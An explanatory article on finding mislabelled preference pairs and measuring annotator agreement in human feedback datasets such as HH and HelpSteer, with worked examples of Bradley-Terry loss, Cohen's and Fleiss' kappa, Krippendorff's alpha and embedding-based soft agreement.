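# Detecting annotation errors and annotator disagreement in human feedback data

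## Human feedback data and what can be wrong with it

Human feedback data consists of people's judgements about texts, mostly texts written by language models. AI developers use this data to train models towards answers people like, and also to test models. The people who make the judgements, called annotators, may be crowdworkers, employees or specialists in a field, and a large dataset can hold hundreds of thousands of their judgements. Some of these are mistakes, while others look like mistakes but are minority opinions. Much of the work of checking a dataset is telling the two apart.

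### Forms of feedback

The most important form of feedback data here is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label that records which response the annotator preferred. The preferred response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks why Lucifer is called the "morning star". One response traces the name to Venus, which shines in the morning sky, and the other states that Lucifer is itself a planet. The participant picked the first.

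A rating places a single response on a scale. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, annotators score helpfulness from 0 to 4, so a correct answer that skips half the question might get a 2. A category is one of a fixed set of labels, as when an annotator of news text marks the word *Durban* as a location. Free-text comments are whatever the annotator writes about the item. One of Wu's participants began a comment with "It provides specific and accurate information."

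Much of the published evidence on errors in preference pairs concerns one dataset, HH, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. The letters stand for "helpful" and "harmless", its two main subsets. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes each record as a prompt, two responses and a crowdworker's choice between them. The training set has 160,800 pairs.

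Developers often use the pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response a score for how much people would like it. They then train the language model to earn high scores, a procedure with the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

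P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices probable, by minimising the negative logarithm of this probability over all pairs. A wrong label is therefore worse than a missing one, because it pushes the scores in the wrong direction. If the model correctly scores A two points above B, a label favouring A gives a loss of 0.13 and barely changes the scores, while a label favouring B gives a loss of 2.13 and pushes on the gap between them more than seven times as hard.

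The usual quality check, the share of test pairs that the reward model orders correctly, can miss this damage. When Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random 10% of HH pairs and retrained the model, that share fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The effect also depends on which labels are wrong. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the narrowest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. People probably also make the most labeling mistakes on pairs with narrow gaps.

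### Incorrect, inconsistent and ambiguous labels

*Annotation Error Detection* (Klie, Webber and Gurevych, 2022) gives definitions that work for most of this subject. A label is incorrect if the item has one true label and the annotator assigned another. For example, in CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of news text in which annotators marked names, someone labelled the city of Durban as a person. An item is ambiguous if at least two labels are valid in its context. In "They were visiting relatives", the word "visiting" can be a verb or an adjective. Labels are inconsistent if an item allows more than one and annotators labelled similar items differently. In CoNLL-2003, annotators labelled "Wimbledon" as a location in the body of one article and as "miscellaneous" in its headline.

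All three carry over to preference pairs, though less neatly. One HH prompt asks whom to call when locked out of a car. The chosen response explains how to get a jump-start through an app, while the rejected one suggests the manufacturer's roadside assistance. That label is about as incorrect as a preference can be. Ambiguity is more common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes label noise from what it calls preference ambiguity, where several outputs are valid because users want different things. For example, one reader values a detailed answer that another finds too long. Sometimes the two responses barely differ in quality. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked five open preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the model agreed with the recorded choice in only 70–80% of pairs. They suggest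 that some of the recorded choices may be arbitrary or rest on near-identical responses.

An annotation error is a label that its own annotator, or a careful reader of the guidelines, would withdraw on inspection. Disagreement is legitimate when an item has different labels that are each defensible under the guidelines. Both definitions depend on what the guidelines specify. "Choose the most helpful and honest response" is enough to decide the locked car example, but it doesn't specify how long an answer should be, so an annotator who prefers short answers isn't breaking a rule.

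The first half of the definition of error, the annotator's own second thoughts, is less reliable than it sounds. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of responses and then justify each choice. On four trials per person, the justification page showed the response they had rejected and presented it as their pick. They didn't notice the switch in 91% of these trials. The comment about "specific and accurate information" comes from one of them, and its writer was praising the answer that calls Lucifer a planet. The page showed only one response, so the experiment tests whether people notice a switch more than whether they would judge differently a second time. But someone who defends a choice they never made will probably defend a misclick too, so it is safer to check a label with a second reader who has not seen it.

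Some labels may not reflect any opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on. When they removed the annotators with the most inconsistent answers, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Answers given without an opinion are different from both mistakes and minority opinions, but you can't tell from a single label which of the three it is.

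Some errors do not come from annotators. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with ratings from a language model, had a scoring bug. According to Wu, correcting the ratings changes the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug by reading the data, months after release.

### Tools for finding errors

Many detection methods need to measure how similar two texts are. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list defines an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It equals the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. In two dimensions, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, which is very high. The arrows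 (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at a right angle, so their similarity is 0.

If a text's nearest neighbours in embedding space all carry one label and the text carries another, its label may be wrong and someone should check it. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on this idea, but measures closeness by the squared straight-line distance between embeddings instead of the cosine. (For embeddings of length 1, that distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so both measures put the neighbours in the same order.) The idea rests on the assumption that texts close in meaning deserve similar scores, but a wrong date can ruin an otherwise perfect answer while hardly changing its embedding.

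Klie and colleagues divide detection methods into flaggers and scorers, and compared nine of each. A flagger marks each label as a suspected error or not. The simplest trains a model on the dataset and flags every label that differs from the model's prediction. A scorer gives each label an error score, which ranks the labels from most to least suspicious. Someone still has to decide how far down the ranking to check. This is inconvenient when the data must be cleaned quickly, but it helps when experts have a fixed number of hours, because they can check the most suspicious labels first.

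Testing either kind requires gold labels, which are labels accepted as correct for the purpose of checking others. They usually come from experts or from several careful annotators. Researchers have sometimes trusted gold labels that were wrong. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) collects estimates of the error rate in well-known datasets, including 6.1% for the test portion of CoNLL-2003 and 23.9% for TACRED, a dataset of relations between people, organisations and places.

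Gold labels make it possible to measure a method's precision, which is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and its recall, which is the share of wrong labels that it flags. If 100 labels in a dataset are wrong and a method flags 80 labels, 48 of which are wrong, its precision is 60% and its recall is 48%. When a method ranks labels by error score, both figures depend on the cut-off for flagging. The AUC (area under the ROC curve) doesn't require a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly picked wrong label has a higher error score than a randomly picked correct one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

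A good AUC can go with poor precision when errors are rare. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, flipped 6.56% of the labels in a sample of 15,000 HH pairs, always in favour of the longer response, and tried to find them again. Their best detector reached an AUC of 0.80. At the cut-off that catches 80% of the flipped labels, it also flags 34% of the others. The others outnumber the flipped labels by fourteen to one, so only about one flag in seven would hit a planted error. (The real precision is probably better, since some labels they left alone were wrong to begin with.)

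### How much of HH is wrong

It is hard to say how many HH labels were wrong to begin with. Three more studies give figures for HH. In *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization*, Huang, Ban and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, audit a random sample. *RLTHF* (2025) reports how many labels a reward model contradicts after training on those same labels. For *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), three annotators checked chosen answers for factual mistakes.

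| Source | Who or what judged | What counts as wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, with the label in view | Wrong order is the main complaint | 18 of 2,000 (0.9%) |
| Min and colleagues, "helpful" split | Four people, without the label | They prefer the rejected response | 13 of 100 |
| Min and colleagues, "helpful-online" split | The same four people | The same | 33 of 100 |
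| *RLTHF* | Reward model trained on HH | Model prefers the rejected response | 25% |
| Pan and colleagues | Cleanlab, error-detection software | Software flags the label | 125,334 of 321,600 (39%) |
| *Wait, that's not an option* | Three people | Chosen answer is factually wrong | Over 40% of 50 |
| Wu | 50 online participants | They prefer the rejected response | 43.9% |

The lowest figure, 0.9%, is the share of pairs that GPT-4 Turbo rejected mainly because the responses were in the wrong order. It would be a mistake to quote it as the error rate of HH, because the prompt told GPT-4 Turbo which response people had chosen and allowed it only one main reason for rejecting a pair. GPT-4 Turbo rejected another 388 pairs because the chosen response was harmful, dishonest or unhelpful, and the 18 pairs counted in the 0.9% exclude any of these that were also in the wrong order. The published rows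 also add up to 498 pairs, not 2,000.

The 39% figure has the opposite weakness. Cleanlab flags labels to which a trained model assigns low probability, and Pan and colleagues report no human check of the flags. The total of 321,600 is twice the number of training pairs, which suggests that they split each pair and labeled the chosen response good and the rejected one bad. A mediocre response that beat a terrible one would then look like an error, even though the annotator chose correctly. Because half the labels would be good and half bad, random guesses would differ from 50% of them. The 39% may mostly mean that it is hard to tell from one response alone whether somebody preferred it to another.

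The 25% includes both annotation errors and correctly labeled pairs that are hard for the model, which was trained on the same labels it is used to check. The factual check measures something different, since a false answer can still be the better of the two.

Wu's participants differed from the HH label in 43.9% of cases, and Anthropic's researchers had differed from the annotators in 37%. Neither number is an error rate, because when two people differ, either may be wrong. Suppose every pair had a right answer and both sides found it independently with the same probability p. They would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the annotators then gives p of about 0.75, so about a quarter of the labels would be wrong. But many pairs have no right answer, so this estimate is too high.

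The blind human check comes closest to testing what auditors usually ask, whether a careful reader would reverse the label. The four readers could call ties, and did so for 18 of the 100 "helpful" pairs and 8 of the 100 "helpful-online" pairs. With only 100 pairs per sample, the estimated error rates have wide margins, roughly 8–21% for "helpful" and 25–43% for "helpful-online". These ranges do not overlap, so HH very likely has no single error rate. "Mislabelled" in that study means that the new readers disagreed with the original one. Two of the four new readers were authors of the paper, and some of the reversals will be differences of taste.

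### The order of an audit

For a dataset that is still being built, Klie and colleagues recommend working in batches: annotate some items, evaluate them, correct the labels or the guidelines, and go on to the next batch. An audit of finished data goes through similar steps once. The auditor first measures agreement between annotators who judged the same items, because when careful annotators rarely agree, few items have a clear correct label against which a detector could identify errors. The auditor then looks for suspect labels, preference pairs or annotators, and has to separate errors from legitimate disagreement among them. Otherwise, the audit will delete minority views without anyone noticing.

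The auditor should test the detector against gold labels from the same dataset before relying on it for the rest of the data. A detector can do worse when its trusted labels come from a different dataset. Min and colleagues' detector compares training pairs with a small trusted set, and its AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.62 when they took that set from HelpSteer2 instead of HH. The auditor should decide which items people reread, and in what order, only after this test. Finally, the auditor can correct, remove or keep a label, and for an ambiguous item can rewrite the guideline or record the spread of opinion instead of a single answer.

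## Measuring agreement on choices and ratings

An auditor can measure agreement only on items that at least two people labelled independently. HH has only one label per pair, so agreement figures for it come from later rereadings. Someone still building a dataset can do better by planning which items get a second or third annotator.

### Planning the overlap

The simplest plan divides the items into fixed sets and gives each set to its own annotators. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI models, split 90 responses into three sets of 30 and had a different two people label each set. If agreement is low on one set, it is hard to tell whether the two people or the 30 responses are the cause. Mixing annotators across items helps separate these causes. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) spread eight annotators over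 90 pairs of responses, so that each pair got three ratings and each annotator rated 33 or 34 pairs.

A second label costs as much as the first, so many projects collect second labels only for a sample. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a second scientist annotated 27 of 82 papers, which gave 908 items with two labels. In *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers compare AI answers to scientific questions, a second expert judged 100 randomly chosen questions in each of four disciplines. Random choice matters because agreement depends heavily on which items are chosen. In *PriorProof* (2026), three people compared pairs of mathematical proofs, and their agreement, measured by kappa (explained below), was 0.75 on 12 standard cases but 0.48 on 64 pairs from a broader sample.

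The number of annotators needed per item depends on the purpose. Two are enough to estimate agreement across a dataset, but they give little information about a single item. If opinion on a pair is evenly split, three annotators will still be unanimous a quarter of the time, while ten will be unanimous about once in 500. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which studies differences in taste, uses at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts.

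A cheaper plan is to add annotators only where the first ones disagree. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) did this in *PrivacyAlign* for messages that AI agents write on a user's behalf. Contested items then have the most annotators, so counting every pair of annotators equally understates agreement. Averaging within each item before averaging across items corrects this, and their published figures use this method.

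### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the number of items with matching labels divided by the number of items. Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 preference pairs:

| | Annotator 2 chooses A | Annotator 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 chooses A | 45 | 15 |
| Annotator 1 chooses B | 15 | 25 |

They agree on 45 + 25 = 70 pairs, or 0.70. Some of this would happen even if neither of them read anything. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for that:

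κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected if both annotators chose A and B at their own rates but without regard to the content. Each annotator here chooses A 60% of the time. By chance they would both choose A in 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of pairs and both choose B in 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so P_e is 0.52. Kappa is then 0.18 / 0.48 = 0.375, so their agreement is 37.5% of the way from chance to perfect. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative kappa means they agreed less often than expected by chance.

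### Rare labels

If the counts are instead 65 (both A), 5 (both B), and 15 for each of the two kinds of disagreement, agreement is still 0.70. But each annotator now chooses A 80% of the time, so chance agreement rises to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and kappa falls to 0.02 / 0.32 = 0.06.

This is because the annotators agree less often on label B after the change. In the first table, when one annotator chose B, the other did too in 25 of 40 cases (63%), compared with 40% expected by chance. After the change, this happened in 5 of 20 cases (25%), compared with 20% expected by chance. If B means "harmful", the annotators in the second case agree that most responses are fine but barely agree on which ones are harmful.

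In Tamber and colleagues' data, annotators marked whether each response leaked private details and whether it left out something relevant. Raw agreement was similar, at 78.4% for leaks and 75.8% for omissions, but kappa was 0.558 for leaks and only 0.120 for omissions. Tamber and colleagues attribute the low kappa largely to the base rate, since annotators marked only 16.5% of responses as omitting something. A low base rate does reduce kappa, but the annotators also disagreed about most of the omissions they marked. With two annotators per response, the percentages imply that both marked an omission in about 4 responses out of 100, and only one did in 24. When one annotator marked an omission, the other agreed about 27% of the time.

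Kappa can stop being useful when one label is very rare. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items on a quality check and the other accepted 199. Agreement was 99.5%, but kappa was exactly 0. On another check both annotators accepted everything, so chance agreement was 1 and kappa was undefined because its formula divides by zero. The sample had too few unacceptable items to test whether the annotators could recognise one, so these results don't show that they were careless.

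Some researchers switch to a different coefficient. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports 83.3% agreement with a kappa of 0.341, and adds a "prevalence-adjusted" kappa of 0.666 as confirmation that 0.341 is too low. With two labels, the adjusted kappa is twice the agreement minus one, so it adds no information to the 83.3%. Gwet's AC1, the main measure in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, uses a chance term that shrinks as labels become more lopsided. It gives 0.42 and 0.56 for the two worked examples, so it rises even though agreement on B falls sharply. That may suit someone who cares about all labels equally. For a label like "harmful", it is better to publish the four counts and the share of one annotator's "harmful" labels that the other confirms.

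### Randomised response order

Preference pairs have an advantage here, because the names A and B mean nothing. If a coin flip decides which response is A, each annotator will choose A about half the time. Chance agreement is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the formula simplifies to

κ ≈ (P_o − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2P_o − 1

When two annotators choose between two responses, an agreement rate of 0.70 gives a kappa of about 0.40. A slight habit of picking the first response hardly changes this. If both annotators pick it 55% of the time, chance agreement rises only from 0.50 to 0.505.

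If A is always the answer from a particular model, the labels can become as lopsided as in the second example. Randomizing which answer is called A would raise that kappa from 0.06 to about 0.40 without changing anyone's choice. Both figures are correct, and the lower one means that the annotators agree on little except that one model is usually better.

When annotators see the responses in different orders, the auditor has to convert choices from screen positions back to responses before comparing them. But it is a mistake to use the preferred text itself as the category. *PriorProof* warns that this makes chance agreement artificially low, because the formula treats annotators as if they could have chosen any text in the dataset, when they had only two to choose from.

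### More annotators, missing labels and ordered scales

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. If item i has n labels and n_ij of them are category j, the agreement on that item is the share of its annotator pairs that match:

P_i = Σ_j n_ij(n_ij − 1) / (n(n − 1))

P_o is the average of P_i over all N items, and P_e is the sum of the squared overall shares of the categories. Kappa then follows from Cohen's formula. In *PriorProof*, the three raters were unanimous on 49 of 76 pairs (P_i = 1) and split two to one on the other 27 (P_i = 1/3), so P_o is 58/76, or 0.763. The shortcut for balanced choices gives an estimated kappa of 0.53, and the published figure is 0.519.

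Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average distance between labels on the same item, and D_e is the average distance between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. For categories, the distance is 0 for identical labels and 1 for different ones. In the first worked example, D_o is 0.30. The dataset has 120 A labels and 80 B labels, so D_e, the probability that two random labels differ, is 2 × 120 × 80 / (200 × 199) = 0.482, and alpha is 0.378. In *Counting on Consensus*, a review of agreement measures, James (2026) calls alpha equivalent to Cohen's kappa when there are two annotators and no missing labels. The two measures are close but not equivalent, because alpha pools the annotators' labels and kappa keeps their rates separate.

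| Measure | Annotators | Missing labels | Ordered scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | Leave the item out | No partial credit |
| Cohen's kappa | The same two throughout | Leave the item out | Only in the weighted version |
| Fleiss' kappa | Any people, the same number per item | Not in the standard form | No partial credit |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number | Yes | Yes, with a suitable distance |

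Krippendorff's alpha is usually the safest choice for feedback data, where many people each label a small part. In *IMPACTeen* (Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026), one person from each of five groups, such as teenagers and teachers, labelled each text, but annotators were not paired consistently and some answers were missing. Cohen's kappa doesn't suit such data because it measures agreement between a fixed pair of annotators. Alpha also works for free text, given a suitable distance function.

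On a scale from 0 to 4, a 3 against a 4 is a much smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 4. Alpha can reflect this by using the squared difference as its distance. Weighted kappa does the same for two annotators. With quadratic weights, a 3 against a 4 counts as 1 and a 0 against a 4 counts as 16. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (2024) uses weighted kappa on the grounds that its 1,000 annotators rarely shared items, though that is the situation alpha handles best. Weighting can be misleading for preferences, because it treats "A is slightly better" against "B is slightly better" as a small disagreement, even though the two labels would train a reward model in opposite directions.

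### Confidence intervals

An agreement figure from 100 pairs is rough. An approximate standard error for kappa is √(P_o(1 − P_o)/n) / (1 − P_e), which is 0.095 in the first worked example. The 95% interval runs from 0.19 to 0.56, and halving its width would take 400 pairs. For plain percentages, the Wilson interval works well even in small samples. For the 49 unanimous pairs out of 76 (64.5%), it runs from 53% to 74%.

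More complicated cases can use the bootstrap, which draws items at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, recomputes the coefficient, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Related labels should stay together in each draw. *PairPref*, which has two situations per pair, resamples whole pairs. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 lawyers compare legal texts and resampled by lawyer, keeping each lawyer's judgements together. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others in 66.2% of cases, with an interval of 61.8% to 70.7%. Treating all 1,530 judgements as independent would have given an interval of roughly 64% to 69%, about half as wide.

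### Agreement by item and topic

A single coefficient can hide large differences between parts of a dataset. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), Fleiss' kappa was 0.63 for ratings of completeness but between 0.12 and 0.27 for relevance, clarity and staying within scope. In *SQuARe* (2023), a dataset of sensitive questions, all annotators agreed on 60% of the questions that ask for predictions but only 28% of the ethical ones. A figure for the whole dataset can also hide changes over time. Alpha for one of the SQuARe labelling tasks fell from 0.51 to 0.28 as collection went on.

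Comparing agreement rates between small groups of questions is risky. Experts in *SciArena* agreed on 87% of healthcare questions and 78% of questions in the humanities and social sciences. With 100 questions in each group, that 9-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it could be due to chance.

Groups of annotators can differ too. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a dataset with an overall Fleiss' kappa of only 0.25, in which annotators within many demographic groups agreed strongly with each other but differed from the majority.

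*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares several measures of disagreement on single items, including the share of annotator pairs that differ and the share of annotators outside the majority. With three annotators and two options, both of these measures can take only two values, so they can only separate unanimous items from split ones.

### Reported levels in preference data

Agreement on preferences is usually moderate, even among specialists. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), experts comparing work from their own occupation agreed 71% of the time. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators choosing among four labels were unanimous on 39% of items. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared answers from six models. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) computes agreement for two older datasets from the individual annotations. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and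 colleagues, 2025) reports by far the highest agreement figure.

| Source | Data | Agreement | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | HelpSteer3, after filtering | not given | weighted kappa 0.890 |
| *SciArena* | Researchers, scientific answers | 82% | weighted kappa 0.76 |
| Tamber and colleagues | Online annotators, agents' messages | 78.1% | kappa 0.606 |
| *GDPval* | Occupational experts | 71% | about 0.42 if choices are balanced |
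| *SocialArena* | Three annotators, four labels | 57% of annotator pairs | not given |
| *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* | Five annotators, ties allowed | 56% | alpha 0.47 |
| *Diverging Preferences* | HelpSteer2, individual annotations | not given | weighted kappa 0.389 |
| *Diverging Preferences* | MultiPref, individual annotations | not given | weighted kappa 0.268 |

The agreement of 0.890 for HelpSteer3 reflects the filtering more than the annotators. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements that agreed most and dropped the pair if any two of those differed by more than 2. If five people each chose between A and B by flipping a coin, at least three would always match, so keeping the best three would produce perfect agreement from random choices. The effect is smaller in HelpSteer3 because its scale has more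 options. In HelpSteer2, removing outlying annotations and unreliable annotators raised kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706.

The filter can also mislead people who use the data. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) held out one HelpSteer3 annotator at a time and looked at pairs where the others agreed on a direction. When the others' average strength was above 1.5, the held-out annotator took the same side in all 3,929 cases. This perfect agreement probably comes from the way NVIDIA selected the data. If two annotators gave a 2 and a third gave a −1, the filter would have removed the pair because the third rating was 3 points away.

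Ties account for much of the remaining disagreement. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 63% of the disagreements were between a tie and a clear choice, and when both annotators picked a side, their kappa averaged 0.68. The alpha of 0.47 is probably too high because the categories were the six models plus "tie". If the categories were instead first, second and tie, with the order shuffled, chance agreement would be at least a third, and annotators who gave the same verdict 56% of the time would have an alpha of at most about 0.34.

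### The limits of fixed thresholds

Many papers sort kappa values into bands. *Stay on Topic, Please* (2021) lists the usual bands: 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Common minimums for alpha are 0.667 and 0.80. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) set both minimums in advance, but its experts reached only 0.53 and 0.49 on their two labelling tasks.

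With balanced choices, annotators must agree more often than these cut-offs suggest: 90% of the time for a kappa of 0.80 and 83% for 0.667. If each annotator independently finds the right answer with probability p, as in the estimate for HH, kappa is (2p − 1)². Two annotators who are each right 90% of the time therefore get a kappa of 0.64, which is below both cut-offs.

The same cut-off also means different things for different labels. Take two annotators who are right 95% of the time. On balanced labels their kappa is 0.81. If only 5% of responses are truly harmful, it drops to 0.45, although their skill is the same. (Their "harmful" labels really are less trustworthy in that case, since half of them are false alarms.)

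Annotators can reach high agreement when the question is factual. *MKA* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.996 for experts who checked work against criteria such as computed values and required fields. A kappa of 0.6 would be alarming on that task but good for a choice between two essays. It is therefore better to compare a kappa with that of careful annotators on the same task, or with that of an earlier batch of the same data.

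### High agreement and shared bias

Agreement shows that annotators are consistent, not that they are right. Two people who always pick the longer response have a kappa of 1. The formula (2p − 1)² holds only if annotators make mistakes independently. If all annotators make the same mistake on 20 of 100 pairs and judge the rest correctly, they agree on every pair but are wrong on 20% of them. James adds that oversimplified guidelines and tight deadlines can raise agreement for the wrong reasons.

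Yang and colleagues tested whether lawyers shared a preference for longer texts. Their legal texts came in three quality levels, and the better ones tended to be longer. For 300 comparisons, they regenerated the weaker text to reverse which of the two was longer, and asked lawyers to judge again. They estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for the better text was associated with length. Some of this may be sound judgement, since careful legal work often needs more words. No agreement coefficient could have revealed the preference for length, because lawyers who share it agree with each other.

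## Measuring agreement on free text with embeddings and other similarity measures

Annotators often explain a choice or rating in their own words. These comments can show why two people disagree, but they rarely match word for word. If one annotator writes "wrong date" and another writes "the year is incorrect", exact matching counts this as a disagreement. Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations*, show how much agreement exact matching can hide. They used chest X-rays that several radiologists had described in free text and also labelled from a fixed list of findings. Kappa was 0.374 for the labels and −0.001 for exact matches between the descriptions.

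### Distances instead of matches

Soft agreement gives partial credit for similar texts. Krippendorff's alpha, 1 − D_o / D_e, can measure this using a distance function for texts. D_o is then the average distance between comments on the same item, and D_e is the average distance between comments on different items. D_e approximates the distance expected by chance, since a comment on another item is roughly what an annotator would write without reading this one.

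Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, list what a distance function needs. It must be symmetric, never negative, and zero only for identical annotations. It must also work for comments on different items, because the expected disagreement, D_e, is calculated entirely from such pairs. So a prompt that shows a language model one response and two comments on it, and asks whether they make the same point, can't be used to calculate D_e.

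Braylan and colleagues also assume the triangle inequality, which says that the distance between two texts is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. They didn't test whether alpha needs this assumption. One minus the cosine violates it. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distance from the first to the last is 1, but the middle vector is only 0.29 from each. This probably does no harm, because alpha only averages distances.

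### Soft kappa step by step

Soft kappa applies the same idea to similarity scores, where 1 means that two comments have the same meaning. The auditor first scores the similarity of each pair of comments on the same item and averages the scores to get P_o. The auditor then shuffles one annotator's comments, so that most are paired with a comment on a different item, and averages the new scores to get P_e. As before, kappa is (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

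Suppose two annotators each comment on three responses, with these similarities:

| | Annotator 2, item 1 | Annotator 2, item 2 | Annotator 2, item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1, item 1 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Annotator 1, item 2 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Annotator 1, item 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The diagonal holds the pairs on the same item, and its average is 0.70. After a random shuffle, each comment is equally likely to be paired with any of the other annotator's three comments, so P_e is the average of all nine cells, 3.6 / 9 = 0.40. Kappa is then 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50.

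If distance is defined as one minus similarity, alpha is 1 − 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.60. This is higher than soft kappa because alpha's D_e leaves out the diagonal. The difference matters only in tiny samples. With 100 items and the same averages, soft kappa would also be 0.60.

Scoring every cell takes a lot of computation when the dataset is large. If two annotators each write 1,000 different comments, the full table has a million cells. Wullschleger and colleagues instead shuffled the comments two or three times and averaged the results, which would take 2,000 or 3,000 comparisons in this example.

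### The baseline behind a raw cosine

Some researchers report only the average cosine between comments on the same item, without correcting for chance agreement. If that average is 0.95 and comments on different items average 0.05, kappa is 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95. If comments on different items average 0.85 instead, kappa is only 0.10 / 0.15, or about 0.67.

Baselines this high are common. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) measured the average cosine similarity between random pairs of texts for 19 embedding models. It was 0.018 for all-MiniLM-L6, 0.696 for E5-large, 0.954 for RoBERTa and 0.996 for GPT-2. With RoBERTa, an average similarity of 0.95 between annotators' comments would be no better than chance. Comments within one dataset also share a topic and vocabulary, which probably raises the baseline further, so auditors have to measure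 it for each dataset.

The same cosine can also indicate different degrees of similarity in different models. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared cosines from six models with human similarity ratings, rescaled to 0–1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one model and 0.189 with another. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher, while 17.5% had a cosine that high with one model and 84.5% with another.

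A model with a high baseline can still be good. The e5-base model was among those with the most inflated scores, but it was also the best of the six at ordering pairs as people did. Its scores occupy a narrow band near the top of the scale, and chance correction largely compensates for that. If a model compresses the similarities in the table above into the range from 0.8 to 1, the diagonal becomes 0.98, 0.96 and 0.88, and every other cell becomes 0.85. The average on the diagonal rises to 0.94, but P_e rises to 0.88, so kappa is still 0.50.

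This works perfectly only if the model compresses the whole scale evenly. For uneven scales, Tacheny fits an increasing function that converts a model's cosines into human ratings. On new pairs, this cut the average gap between two models' scores from 0.181 to less than 0.08. The conversion carried over poorly to two datasets where people had rated how related sentences were rather than how similar, and it moved the scores of three of the six models further from the human ratings. Calibration should therefore use ratings of the same kind of comment as those being compared.

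Szczęsny and colleagues asked annotators to describe attempts to influence teenagers, including what the influencer wanted, what might follow and how the target reacted. They report average cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92 for these descriptions, but no baseline. For the English version they used DeBERTa-v3, a general language model not specifically trained to compare sentences, and Parupudi found high baselines for most models of that kind. In one of their sample texts, a mother criticises her son's ripped jeans, and two annotators disagree about how he reacted. One wrote that he increasingly believes her, while the other wrote that he defends his own opinions.

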